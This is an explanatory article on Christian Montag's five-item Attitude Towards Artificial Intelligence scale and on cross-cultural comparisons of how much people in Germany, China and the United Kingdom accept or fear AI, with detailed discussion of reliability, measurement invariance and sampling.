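# Christian Montag's cross-cultural studies of fear and acceptance of AI

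## The five-item questionnaire behind the comparisons

Christian Montag is a psychologist who studies how digital technology, and more recently artificial intelligence (AI), affects the mind. He was a full professor at Ulm University in Germany from 2014 to 2024 and has worked at the University of Macau since April 2025. From 2016 to 2022 he also held a post at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu, where he and his colleagues recruited many of their first Chinese participants. With Cornelia Sindermann, his main co-author on this subject, and later with Raian Ali, he studied how far people accept or fear AI and whether this differs between countries.

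That required a questionnaire that people could fill in quickly in several languages. In *Assessing the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence*, Sindermann, Sha and colleagues (2021) presented the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence (ATAI) scale in German, Chinese and English. Respondents rate five statements from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 10 ("strongly agree"). The acceptance score is the average rating of the two favourable statements, and the fear score is the average rating of the three unfavourable ones. The last column below shows an invented respondent's answers.

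| Statement | Counts towards | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| I fear artificial intelligence. | Fear | 6 |
| I trust artificial intelligence. | Acceptance | 7 |
| Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind. | Fear | 4 |
| Artificial intelligence will benefit humankind. | Acceptance | 9 |
| Artificial intelligence will cause many job losses. | Fear | 8 |

This person's acceptance score is (7 + 9) / 2 = 8, and the fear score is (6 + 4 + 8) / 3 = 6. Both are above the midpoint of 5. The scale has no overall score that combines them.

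### Where the statements came from

Shortly before the study, the German media were debating whether AI would eliminate jobs or harm humankind. They often cited job losses as a reason to fear AI, and the prospect of living and working more effectively as a reason to accept it. Sindermann and colleagues based the five statements on the main points of that debate.

Sindermann and colleagues did not write a large pool of candidate statements, try them out on a sample and keep the ones that worked best, as questionnaire designers more often do. They list this as a limitation and explain that they lacked the money to build a large pool in three languages at once. The scale therefore covers what one country's media were arguing about at one moment, which matters when people in other countries fill it in.

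Two bilingual researchers, working independently, translated the original German items into Chinese and English and then back into German. The team compared the back-translations with the original and adjusted the wording where necessary, and native speakers checked the language. This procedure catches outright errors better than shades of meaning. For example, the German statement about benefit uses *Bereicherung*, which is closer to "enrichment" than to "benefit", and the Chinese version also uses a verb for enriching.

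### Why acceptance and fear get separate scores

Treating fear as the absence of acceptance, by reversing the three fear ratings and averaging all five, would be simpler but could give the same score to people with very different feelings about AI. The invented respondent, whose feelings are strong and mixed, would score 5.6. So would somebody with hardly any feelings about AI who answers 6 to both favourable statements and 5, 5 and 4 to the unfavourable ones.

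Psychologists use factors to help judge whether real people differ in this way. A factor is an attitude that nobody can observe directly but that would explain why answers to certain statements rise and fall together. A factor loading measures how strongly one statement is linked to its factor, and is usually between 0 and 1 in standardised form. In the German sample, the statement "I fear artificial intelligence" had a loading of 0.83 on the fear factor, so the factor accounted for about 69 per cent (0.83 squared) of the differences in how people answered it. The two favourable statements had loadings of about 0.7 on the acceptance factor. The job-loss statement fitted the fear factor much less well, especially in China.

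Sindermann and colleagues kept any dimension that captured more of the variation in the five answers than a single statement would, meaning an eigenvalue above 1. The first two dimensions had eigenvalues of 2.26 and 1.06 in Germany, and 2.38 and 1.20 in China. The rule therefore gave two dimensions in both countries, though only narrowly in Germany. In a small additional Chinese survey, the second eigenvalue was 0.98, but the team still kept two dimensions.

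People who accept AI more tend to fear it less. Montag and Ali (2025), in *Can We Assess Attitudes Toward AI with Single Items?*, gave the ATAI scale to 386 German speakers. Acceptance and fear correlated at −0.57 among those who knew ChatGPT and at −0.62 among those who did not. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation.) Correlations of this size allow for many exceptions. In an article for the University of Macau's magazine, Montag describes some participants in a Chinese sample who were both enthusiastic about AI's potential and anxious about it.

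A scale also has to be consistent, and the usual measure of that is Cronbach's alpha. It is higher when the answers to a scale's statements go together more closely, and also when there are more statements. If the statements vary about equally, k of them with an average correlation of r between them give

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For the ATAI scale, alpha was 0.65 for acceptance and 0.66 for fear in Germany, and 0.73 and 0.61 in China. Researchers commonly look for 0.7 or more. Sindermann and colleagues considered the values acceptable for so few statements, and the formula for alpha mostly supports that judgment. An alpha of 0.66 from three statements implies an average correlation of about 0.39 between them, and twelve statements that correlated equally well would reach 0.89. The values are low mainly because the scale is short, but an individual's score is still just as noisy.

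### Do the scores predict anything?

Sindermann and colleagues tested the scale against people's willingness to use particular products. The participants were 461 people in Germany and 413 in China, most of them students. They saw a picture and a short description of self-driving cars, the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, the robot Pepper, which greets visitors and can hold a conversation, and Erica, an android built to look like a woman. They rated their willingness to use or interact with each one from 0 to 10. They also rated their trust in each product, but the team left those ratings out of the test because the ATAI scale contains a statement about trust, and the shared word could have inflated the correlations.

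| Willingness to use | Acceptance, Germany | Acceptance, China | Fear, Germany | Fear, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | 0.47 | 0.46 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| Siri | 0.31 | 0.35 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Alexa | 0.36 | 0.45 | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Pepper | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.13 | −0.23 |
| Erica | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.18 | −0.15 |

The figures are rank correlations, which compare people's order on one measure with their order on the other, adjusted for age. All are in the expected direction, and none differed significantly between the two countries. This is decent evidence that the scores relate to willingness in much the same way in Germany and China. The level of willingness could still differ. The average rating for Erica, for example, was 1.26 in Germany and 4.62 in China.

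Acceptance predicted willingness much better than fear did. People may be willing to use a technology that worries them as long as they also see some good in it. Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with any questionnaire statement, which would raise their scores for acceptance, fear and willingness, since all three are agreement ratings. This tendency would push the acceptance correlations up and the fear correlations towards zero. The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

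Most of these ratings were also for products the participants had never used. Only about 3 per cent of the German participants had used a self-driving car, 3 per cent had used Alexa, and one person had interacted with Pepper. The Chinese figures were similar, except that 65 per cent had used Siri, compared with 26 per cent in Germany. For most products, then, the scale predicted stated intentions rather than behaviour.

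The order of the survey might also have influenced the answers, because participants read a short introduction about AI in daily life and rated the products before they reached the ATAI statements. The team therefore surveyed another 82 people in Chengdu without the introduction and without any hint that the products involved AI. Acceptance again correlated with willingness, from 0.20 for Siri to 0.52 for self-driving cars, and no correlation differed significantly from the main Chinese sample. This suggests there was no large distortion, but with 82 people, a moderate one could easily have gone unnoticed.

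Montag and Ali later extended the test to chatbots. They found that all the attitude measures in their study were associated with trust in ChatGPT, and in a first sample of 151 German speakers the ATAI acceptance score was the best predictor. However, the word "trust" appears in both the acceptance items and the outcome measure, an overlap that Sindermann and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

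### What five general statements leave out

A respondent who reads "I trust artificial intelligence" has to decide what kind of AI it refers to. Montag concedes in his magazine article that some people may think of the Terminator and others of a voice assistant. He argues that general attitudes still have some diagnostic value because they are associated with trust in, or use of, particular systems such as ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot. That seems fair as far as it goes, but two people with the same acceptance score could still disagree about specific uses of AI. When Schepman and Rodway (2020) had people in Britain rate such uses in *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, respondents were positive about those built on large amounts of data, as in astronomy or pharmacology, and negative about medical treatment and psychological counselling.

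The fear score has a similar gap. It covers fear in general, the destruction of humankind and job losses. A person whose one worry is surveillance, or a machine's mistakes in a hospital, can express it only through the general fear statement.

Researchers have since dealt with part of the problem by naming a specific technology. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* tested two questionnaires on 576 Chinese users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Like the ATAI scale, each questionnaire had two statements about acceptance and three about fear. Confirmatory tests again supported two factors.

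### Longer and one-dimensional alternatives

Schepman and Rodway's questionnaire, the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), also keeps favourable and unfavourable attitudes apart but uses far more statements. They started with 32 and kept 20, twelve positive and eight negative. The negative ones include spying, errors, unethical use by organisations and AI taking control of people, so a researcher can see which concern is affecting a score. The instructions also tell respondents what "artificial intelligence" means. In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2022) report alphas of 0.88 and 0.82 for the two subscales in a British sample of 304. A two-factor model fitted clearly better than a one-factor model, and they advise against averaging all 20 items.

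Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, argue instead that acceptance and fear are two ends of one spectrum, and they criticise the ATAI scale for its low reliability. Their alternative, the ATTARI-12, has twelve statements about thoughts, feelings and intended behaviour, half of them negative. The score is the average of all twelve answers after the negative ones are reversed, according to Chemnitz University of Technology's *ATTARI* page. Alpha was 0.93 among 490 Americans, and scores from 150 German students correlated at 0.80 with their scores about a month later. The ATTARI-12 is a better choice than the ATAI scale for anyone who needs one reliable score per person.

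It is harder to say whether one score is enough. A one-factor model did not fit the ATTARI-12 answers well either. Stein and colleagues got a good fit only after adding a second factor for the negatively worded statements. They treat that factor as a by-product of wording and note that the general attitude explained 79 per cent of the variation the statements shared. Someone who thinks acceptance and fear are separate attitudes could instead interpret the second factor as fear.

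The ATAI scale is too noisy to settle this, because noise makes any correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. With the alphas from the first German sample, Montag and Ali's correlation of −0.57 becomes roughly −0.87, which is close to a single dimension. This is a rough figure, since the alphas in their own sample may have been higher. By contrast, the two scores on the longer GAAIS correlated at only 0.40 in the British sample, with the negative answers reversed, and the same correction raises that to just 0.47.

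Krägeloh, Melekhov and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, also distinguish two attitudes, after testing 96 candidate statements on 604 American adults. They also see limits in very short questionnaires such as the ATAI scale, which they consider useful for a quick assessment but too narrow for detailed themes. They think it is also prone to floor and ceiling effects, where many people get the lowest or highest possible score and the scale can no longer tell them apart.

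The ATAI scale takes almost no time to complete, so researchers can add it to a survey about something else, in any of three languages. Its basic structure has also been replicated outside Montag's group. In *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI*, Vo, Chen and Woode gave the ATAI and the GAAIS to 1,076 Australian adults and found the original two factors in each. When 426 of them answered again six months later, four of the five ATAI statements and twelve of the twenty GAAIS statements showed strong retest reliability. Schepman and Rodway (2026) have also shortened the GAAIS, cutting it to ten statements in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* while keeping the two separate scores.

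## Germany, China and the United Kingdom: the first comparison

Sindermann and colleagues made the first comparison between countries in the article that introduced the ATAI scale. They added a small British sample to the German and Chinese ones for this comparison.

| | Germany | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 461 | 413 | 84 |
| Women | 75% | 35% | 77% |
| Students | 91% | 89% | 82% |
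| Mean age | 22.3 | 21.2 | 25.2 |
| Place of recruitment | Ulm | Chengdu (284) and Beijing (129) | London |

All three are convenience samples, meaning the researchers recruited people who were easy to reach and did not try to represent the population. The participants were similar in age and education. They differed more in gender, and probably in what they studied, since the Chinese participants came from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China and the Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture.

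### Much higher acceptance, slightly lower fear

The average scores, on the scale from 0 to 10, were as follows.

| | Acceptance: all | Men | Women | Fear: all | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.81 | 5.75 | 4.50 | 4.64 | 4.04 | 4.84 |
| China | 6.88 | 6.99 | 6.67 | 4.24 | 4.20 | 4.31 |
| United Kingdom | 5.22 | 5.92 | 5.02 | 5.15 | 4.93 | 5.22 |

The Chinese participants accepted AI most and feared it least. Sindermann and colleagues tested the differences with an analysis that allowed for gender and age. Country accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in acceptance but only about 1 per cent of the variation in fear. (These figures are partial eta squared, which leaves out the variation that the other factors in the analysis explain.)

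The standardised difference, or Cohen's d, is another way to express the size of a gap. It divides the gap between two averages by the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within the groups vary. The article does not give it for the countries, but a reader can calculate it from the published figures. For Germany and China,

acceptance: d = (6.88 − 4.81) / 1.96 ≈ 1.05

fear: d = (4.64 − 4.24) / 1.94 ≈ 0.2

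If the scores follow a bell curve, the average Chinese participant was more accepting of AI than about 85 per cent of the Germans and less fearful of it than about 58 per cent. A figure of 50 per cent would mean no difference between the two groups.

The British figures are less precise because they come from 84 people, only 19 of them men. The British fear average has a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. It is 0.91 points above the Chinese average, more than twice the gap between Germany and China. The statistically significant result for fear comes from a comparison of all three countries at once, so it does not establish that the German and Chinese participants differed. The British participants also took a shorter survey, without the AI products that the others read about and rated first.

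### How much of the gap is a difference between men and women

German men scored 1.25 points higher than German women on acceptance and 0.80 points lower on fear. In the main Chinese sample, the corresponding differences were 0.32 and 0.11. Most of the German participants were women and most of the Chinese participants were men, so part of the gap between the overall averages reflects the gender makeup of the samples, which the statistical tests take into account.

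A simple correction is to give men and women equal weight in each country. German acceptance then becomes (5.75 + 4.50) / 2 = 5.125 and Chinese acceptance (6.99 + 6.67) / 2 = 6.83, so the gap shrinks from 2.07 to about 1.7 points. The same calculation for fear gives 4.44 and 4.255, shrinking the gap from 0.40 to about 0.19. Each corrected gap has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so the fear gap could easily be due to chance. The acceptance gap is far larger than the margin of error.

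The remaining fear gap comes entirely from the women. Chinese women scored 0.53 points below German women, but Chinese men scored slightly above German men.

Sindermann and colleagues suggest that men and women in China may generally differ less on questions about technology, or that recruiting at a technical university reduced the difference. Their control survey of 33 men and 49 women in Chengdu fits neither idea well. Everyone in it came from the same technical university, yet men scored 0.93 points higher than women on acceptance and 1.03 points lower on fear, which is close to the German pattern. The sample was small, so these figures are rough, and the gender pattern did not differ significantly from the one in the main Chinese sample. Chinese men were slightly more fearful than German men in one sample and less fearful in the other (3.37 against 4.04). It is hard to say from this study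 whether there is a fear gap at all, and Montag's group did not find one again in later samples.

The control survey does support the acceptance gap. Women made up 60 per cent of that sample, and its average acceptance was still 6.93.

### Whether the same answer means the same thing

These calculations only make sense if a 7 in Chengdu expresses the same attitude as a 7 in Ulm. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. To test it, they describe the average answer to each statement as

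average answer = intercept + loading × average attitude.

The loading is how many points the answer rises when the attitude becomes one unit stronger. The intercept covers everything else that makes a statement easy or hard to agree with, such as its translation or local habits of answering. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) describes a series of increasingly strict levels of invariance, the first three of which matter here.

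| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare | Result for the ATAI scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements reflect which attitude | Nothing yet | Accepted, despite poor fit in China |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships with other variables | Held |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average attitudes | Failed |

Even the configural result is weak. Researchers usually want a comparative fit index (CFI) above 0.90 and an error index called RMSEA below 0.08. The German sample met both standards, with a CFI of 0.976 and an RMSEA of 0.075. The British sample met only the first, with 0.933 and 0.127, and the Chinese sample met neither, with 0.870 and 0.202. The division into two acceptance statements and three fear statements fit the Chinese answers rather poorly.

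At the metric level, requiring equal loadings did not make the model fit significantly worse (p = 0.255). With so few British participants, though, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

The failure of scalar invariance matters most for comparing the country averages. Suppose that people in Germany and China are equally afraid of AI, but German respondents score 1.2 points higher on one of the three fear statements, perhaps because of its wording. The fear score is the average of the three answers, so the German score would rise by 1.2 / 3 = 0.4 points, enough to produce the whole observed gap.

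It would take a much larger distortion to produce the acceptance gap. Answers in China would have to be inflated by about 4.1 points on one of the two favourable statements, or by about 2 points on both. After the gender correction, the figures are still 3.4 points for one statement or 1.7 for both. Distortions of that size are possible but would be blatant. The failed test does not show how large the distortion was or in which direction, so the distortion could also be hiding part of a real difference.

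Researchers can sometimes still compare groups if there is partial invariance, meaning that at least two statements per attitude have equal loadings and intercepts across groups. Leitgöb and colleagues cite simulation studies with conflicting results on whether this is enough. Acceptance has only two statements, so both would have to meet this condition. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) recommends that when only some intercepts are equal, researchers compare the attitude levels estimated by the statistical model, because simple averages, which are what ATAI scores are, can mislead.

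Leitgöb and colleagues note that survey data rarely meet the full standard. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country study of public support for military AI, found equal loadings across countries but not equal intercepts when it treated support as a single attitude. The researchers advise treating the country averages as approximate.

Sindermann and colleagues likewise ask readers to interpret their averages with caution. They reported them for completeness and because they considered them important for understanding the data. They also argue that the scale works across cultures because its correlations with willingness to use AI products are similar across countries. This doesn't show that the averages are comparable, because the correlations within a country would stay the same if everyone there answered a point higher.

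### Wording, and the problem with job losses

The article does not identify which statements caused scalar invariance to fail. Leaving out the statement about job losses improved the fit, especially in China, but the intercepts still differed, so at least one other statement must function differently across the three samples.

Translation is one possible reason, especially for the British results. Somebody could agree that AI will benefit humankind without agreeing that it will enrich humankind, which is the German and Chinese wording. Another statement is about "many job losses" in English but a lot of unemployment (*Arbeitslosigkeit*) in German. A person who expects new jobs to replace the old ones could agree with the English statement and reject the German one. Both differences would tend to raise British scores relative to German ones, and British participants did score higher, by 0.41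 points on acceptance and 0.51 on fear. The study cannot show whether wording was the reason.

The job-loss statement is also a weak measure of fear. Its standardised loading was 0.42 in Germany, 0.29 in the United Kingdom and 0.23 in China, while Leitgöb and colleagues give 0.3 to 0.4 as a rough minimum. In China, the fear factor therefore accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers to it. The statement still makes up a third of the fear score, so someone who calmly expects AI to eliminate many jobs will score as more afraid than they are.

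Sindermann and colleagues offer two reasons for the low Chinese loading. Students at a technical university probably expect to work with AI, and with unemployment at around 4 per cent, Chinese students may not have considered it a serious problem. The first reason does not fit well with the control survey, in which the loading was 0.40 among people at the same technical university, although a sample of 82 gives only a rough estimate. Sindermann and colleagues also cite experiments by Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni suggesting that people would rather see other workers replaced by humans than by machines, but would rather lose their own job to a machine. The ATAI statement does not specify whose jobs will be lost.

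More recent Chinese data help to separate expecting job losses from fearing AI. For *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language Models Scale* (2026), Sameha AlShakhsi, Montag and colleagues surveyed 576 language-model users. Participants rated the original ATAI statements and two adapted sets, one about language models in general and one about the model each person used most.

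| Average agreement, 0 to 10 | AI | Language models in general | The model they used most |
|---|---|---|---|
| I fear it | 2.47 | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| It will destroy humankind | 1.49 | 1.33 | 1.18 |
| It will cause many job losses | 4.45 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

The job-loss statement contributes more than half of the total fear score in every column. The three fear statements also had low internal consistency for language models, with Cronbach's alphas of 0.54 and 0.55, compared with 0.78 and 0.74 in an earlier British study of the same scales. Alpha for the original ATAI statements was a more typical 0.68.

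AlShakhsi and colleagues conclude that Chinese respondents distinguish practical concerns about employment from broader fears, which fits the numbers well. They also suggest that existential risk is more central to Chinese fear of AI than economic or personal concerns, because the statement about destroying humankind had the highest loading. A high loading means that the few people who agree with the statement also tend to agree with the other fear statements. It does not measure how many people agree, and the average of 1.33 shows that most did not.

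The language-model scale passed the scalar test, but only in a comparison of lighter and heavier users within China, so the result doesn't show whether scores can be compared between countries.

### Could the Chinese participants simply have agreed more?

Some people tend to agree with any statement, and some tend to choose the middle of the scale. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, review evidence that such habits distort both averages and correlations. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of survey questions about family and gender roles in Europe, explains that these habits can also cause a scalar test to fail, because a tendency to agree raises the intercepts.

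Two papers give some reason to expect people in these countries to differ in how they answer survey questions. In *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, Smith, Vignoles and colleagues analysed answers from 7,122 adults in 33 nations and found that people agreed more with survey statements in cultures that favour harmony, similarity and openness to influence. In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Harzing (2017) summarises a 26-country study in which people in Northern and Western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in most other regions. Respondents in China agreed about as often as the average, rarely disagreed and often chose the middle option.

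A general tendency to agree cannot by itself explain why Chinese participants reported more acceptance and less fear of AI than German participants, because it would raise both scores. If, for example, it added half a point to every Chinese answer, correcting for it would reduce the acceptance gap from 2.07 to 1.57 points but widen the fear gap from 0.40 to 0.90.

Subtracting fear from acceptance cancels out a uniform tendency to agree, and leaves 2.64 for China, 0.17 for Germany and 0.07 for the United Kingdom. China still stands out, while the German and British participants are nearly identical. The British participants may therefore have agreed with everything about half a point more than the Germans did, although research on response styles gives no particular reason to expect this difference between the two countries.

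A preference for the middle of the scale does not explain the acceptance gap either, because it would have pulled the Chinese acceptance average down towards 5. It may well have affected the answers, though, since Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas cite a study that found this preference on scales with nine or more options, and the ATAI scale has eleven.

The gap between the Chinese and German ratings varied by product, which is further evidence that the Chinese participants did not simply give everything a higher number. Their average willingness to use Alexa was 2.92 points above the German average, but their willingness to use self-driving cars was only 0.50 points above. German men were more willing to use self-driving cars than Chinese men were (6.93 versus 6.05).

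A habit of answering that affects acceptance and fear ratings differently is harder to rule out. For example, people might avoid criticising a technology that their government promotes, which would raise their acceptance ratings and lower their fear ratings. The study did not measure any such tendency.

### Investment in AI, or recruitment at technical universities?

Sindermann and colleagues note that the Chinese results are in line with the people, time and money that China has put into AI, and with the growing impact of its AI research. This explanation may be right, but they did not ask participants what they knew or thought about either, so it rests only on the match between the results and these facts about China.

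Their other explanation is that many of the Chinese participants came from a technical university, where students may be unusually enthusiastic about AI. These students made up 69 per cent of the sample, and the rest came from a university of civil engineering and architecture, so the effect could extend further than the authors suggest. The article does not report separate averages for Chengdu and Beijing, or for students of different subjects.

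In the control survey, which had no introduction about AI, the average fear score was 3.99. Neither average fear nor average acceptance differed significantly from the main Chinese sample, so the introduction probably did not cause the high Chinese acceptance. But Sindermann and colleagues recruited both groups at the university in Chengdu, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the university. That would require Chinese participants from outside technical universities or German participants from inside them.

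## Germany and China again: what held up with different samples

For a second comparison, *Acceptance and Fear of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Sindermann, Yang and colleagues gave the ATAI scale to 879 people in China and 367 in Germany. They recruited the Chinese participants through a non-technical university, and no one in either sample had taken part in the first study.

The Chinese participants were students from general psychology courses at Tianjin Normal University and friends they invited. About 93 per cent were undergraduates. The German participants were adults who answered an open online survey about technology use, which the team advertised on social media, television and elsewhere. About half had a university degree. Both groups are still convenience samples.

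| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 367 | 879 |
| Women | 63% | 75% |
| Mean age | 35.3 | 21.0 |
| Acceptance, all | 4.26 | 6.50 |
| Acceptance, men | 4.62 | 6.63 |
| Acceptance, women | 4.05 | 6.45 |
| Fear, all | 4.09 | 4.09 |
| Fear, men | 3.96 | 4.10 |
| Fear, women | 4.17 | 4.09 |
| Alpha, acceptance | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Alpha, fear | 0.74 | 0.55 |

### The acceptance gap held up

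The Chinese participants again accepted AI far more. The gap was 2.24 points, compared with 2.07 in the first study, and the standardised difference was about 1.2. The article does not say how much of the variation goes with country, but this follows from its test statistic, F(1, 1242) = 327.76:

partial eta squared = 327.76 / (327.76 + 1,242) ≈ 0.21

That is about 21 per cent. The 13 per cent from the first study is not directly comparable, because that analysis also included the British sample and age.

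This time the gender makeup of the samples narrows the gap in acceptance, because women accepted AI somewhat less than men in both countries and the Chinese sample had the higher share of women. Giving men and women equal weight leaves the gap at about 2.2 points.

The Germans were also 14 years older on average, but that does not seem to matter much. Age and acceptance were so weakly related within the German sample that someone 14 years younger would be expected to score only about 0.14 points higher. In China, older participants accepted AI slightly more, though few were much older than 21.

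The result also weakens the idea that technical universities produced the high Chinese scores. Acceptance in Tianjin was 0.2 points lower among women and 0.4 points lower among men than in the first Chinese sample. Some of that drop may reflect the type of university, but even the whole drop is small compared with the gap of more than two points between China and Germany.

The doubts about the questionnaire remain, because Sindermann and colleagues used the same translations as before and report no new test of scalar invariance. But Chinese answers to both favourable statements would have to be more than two points too high for a flaw in the questionnaire to explain the gap.

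### Why the difference in fear disappeared

The German and Chinese samples had the same average fear score, 4.09. Sindermann and colleagues had expected lower fear in China and call the result surprising. They point out that the first German sample came from a university while the second was more varied, and that the difference in fear was already small in the first comparison. They conclude that the difference may be negligible.

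The averages partly support this reading. Since the first study, fear fell by 0.55 points in Germany, compared with 0.15 in China. The German decline was almost entirely among women, whose average fell from 4.84 to 4.17. Women's smaller share of the second German sample accounts for only about 0.1 points of the decline. Age does not explain it either, since age had practically no relationship with fear in that sample.

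It is unclear why German fear fell. German acceptance fell too, by 0.55 points, although people who choose to answer a survey about technology should accept AI more if they are less afraid of it. A group that agreed less with every statement would show equal declines in fear and acceptance, but this can't fully explain the results, because German men's acceptance fell by 1.13 points while their fear barely changed. The setting also differed, since the second group answered the ATAI statements as part of a broader survey, not after the first study's introduction and product ratings.

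The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. The second fear comparison has a margin of error of about 0.25 points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile with the original gap of 0.40 points but consistent with the 0.19-point gap that remained after the correction for gender.

The low alpha of 0.55 for fear in China implies an average correlation of only about 0.29 between the three fear statements, compared with 0.49 in Germany. Random noise in the answers doesn't push an average up or down, so it cannot have hidden a gap between the countries. But equal averages can still hide differences on individual statements, because answers of 2, 2 and 8 give the same fear score as answers of 4, 4 and 4. For example, Chinese participants could have expected more job losses than German participants, worried less about the destruction of humankind, and still had the same average. The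 article gives no averages for the individual statements, so readers can't check this.

### Personality explains very little

The main purpose of this study was to see whether attitudes towards AI are related to the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel anxious). Country differences were a secondary question.

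Neuroticism correlated with fear of AI at 0.14 in both countries, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variation. The link is fragile. Sindermann and colleagues ran ten tests in each sample, so their correction for multiple testing required the smallest p-value to be below 0.005, and the German correlation missed that threshold at 0.006. The Chinese correlation passed, but the link narrowly lost significance (p = 0.059) in a regression that included age, gender and the other traits related to fear.

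Sindermann and colleagues still regard the link as real, partly because they had predicted it. That seems reasonable, since two separate samples gave the same figure, but the link is too weak to reveal much about any individual.

No other link appeared in both samples. In the Chinese regressions, more open and more agreeable people accepted AI more, and more agreeable people feared it less. The German correlations with these traits were close to zero. For fear, the smaller German sample may simply have been too small to detect weak links, since none of the fear correlations differed significantly between the countries.

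Personality does not help explain the acceptance gap either. Openness was the trait most closely related to acceptance in China, but the Chinese participants scored lower on it than the Germans.

### A larger sample of German adults

Germans in a broader sample also scored well below the Chinese students on acceptance. *The darker side of positive AI attitudes* (Montag and Elhai, 2025), a study of social media use, draws on answers from 1,048 German adults with a mean age of 45. A survey company recruited them and was told to find roughly equal numbers of men and women across a wide range of ages.

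These participants rated the ATAI statements from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 10, and the article reports sums, not averages. Dividing each sum by the number of statements gives 3.10 for acceptance and 2.73 for fear. Stretching these onto the original scale gives

acceptance: (3.10 − 1) / 4 × 10 ≈ 5.2

fear: (2.73 − 1) / 4 × 10 ≈ 4.3

The conversion is rough because people do not use a five-point scale like a shortened eleven-point one. Someone who would have answered 6 out of 10 must choose between 3, which converts to 5, and 4, which converts to 7.5. The converted average will be too low if most of these people choose 3 and too high if most choose 4.

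Even with some allowance for this, acceptance was fairly clearly higher in China. Average acceptance was between about 4.3 and 5.2 in the three German samples and between 6.5 and 6.9 in the three Chinese student samples, including the small control survey. The ranges for fear overlap, at 4.1 to 4.6 in Germany and 4.0 to 4.2 in China. The 576 Chinese language-model users in the 2026 study had a much lower fear score, about 2.8 on the original ATAI statements, but people who fear AI are less likely to be in a sample of users.

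Montag and Elhai also show how much recruitment can matter within one country. They compared the 92 participants who did not use social media with 92 users of the same gender and nearly the same age. The users' acceptance was about one point higher on the converted scale, almost half the gap between Germany and China. An online survey advertised on social media could therefore easily give a misleading average for a country.

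### What national surveys found

Larger surveys by other organisations do not rely on students, though none used the ATAI scale. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covers 48,340 people in 47 countries, surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025. Each country's sample had at least 1,001 people and was meant to match the adult population in age, gender and region. *Familiarity breeds trust in AI*, by the public relations firm Edelman, reports a smaller poll of five countries from autumn 2025.

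| | China | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI (University of Melbourne and KPMG) | 68% | 32% | 42% |
| Trust in AI (Edelman) | 87% | 39% | 36% |

Both surveys found much higher trust in AI in China than in Germany, so the acceptance gap is unlikely to come only from the use of student samples. However, trust is just one of the two ATAI acceptance statements, and the first survey defined it more broadly, as a willingness to rely on an AI system's output and to share information with it.

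Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Who lets AI take over?*, looked at specific uses of AI. They used a 2023 survey that asked 30,994 internet users in 35 countries whether they would let AI diagnose them, teach their child, talk them through a minor mental health problem or help them as a companion with daily tasks. China ranked near the top for acceptance and the United Kingdom near the bottom, even after the researchers adjusted for gender, trust in online information, optimism, life satisfaction, anxiety and loneliness. Montag's frequent collaborator Raian Ali is a co-author, but the survey came from a Saudi cultural centre. People can accept AI in general and still not want it as a doctor. On average, 76 per cent would accept an AI companion but only 45 per cent an AI doctor.

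The evidence on fear is less consistent with the ATAI results. For *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each country to rate from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. China was among the three least fearful countries, all with averages below 53, while India, Saudi Arabia and the United States averaged above 64. Germany was in between, according to the Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace*. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 43 per cent of people in China felt at least moderately worried about AI, compared with 64 per cent across the advanced economies.

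These surveys suggest that Chinese adults may be less afraid of AI than German adults. The ATAI studies could have missed this because they measure fear partly by whether people agree that AI will cause job losses, which many people expect without much alarm. When YouGov polled nine Western countries in August 2025, the most common view in each was that AI would eliminate more jobs than it created, yet at least 67 per cent of workers in each were not worried about their own current job.

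Another possibility is that students and the general population differ. But Yankouskaya and colleagues warn that national online surveys often include too many urban, educated and digitally skilled people, which could make a country look more favourable towards AI than it is.

Later polls help to interpret the British sample, which had only 84 people. They scored higher than the Germans on both acceptance and fear, and the higher fear fits well with the polls. In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62 per cent of people in Britain said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with 41 per cent in Germany in the same 32-country survey (Ipsos, 2026).

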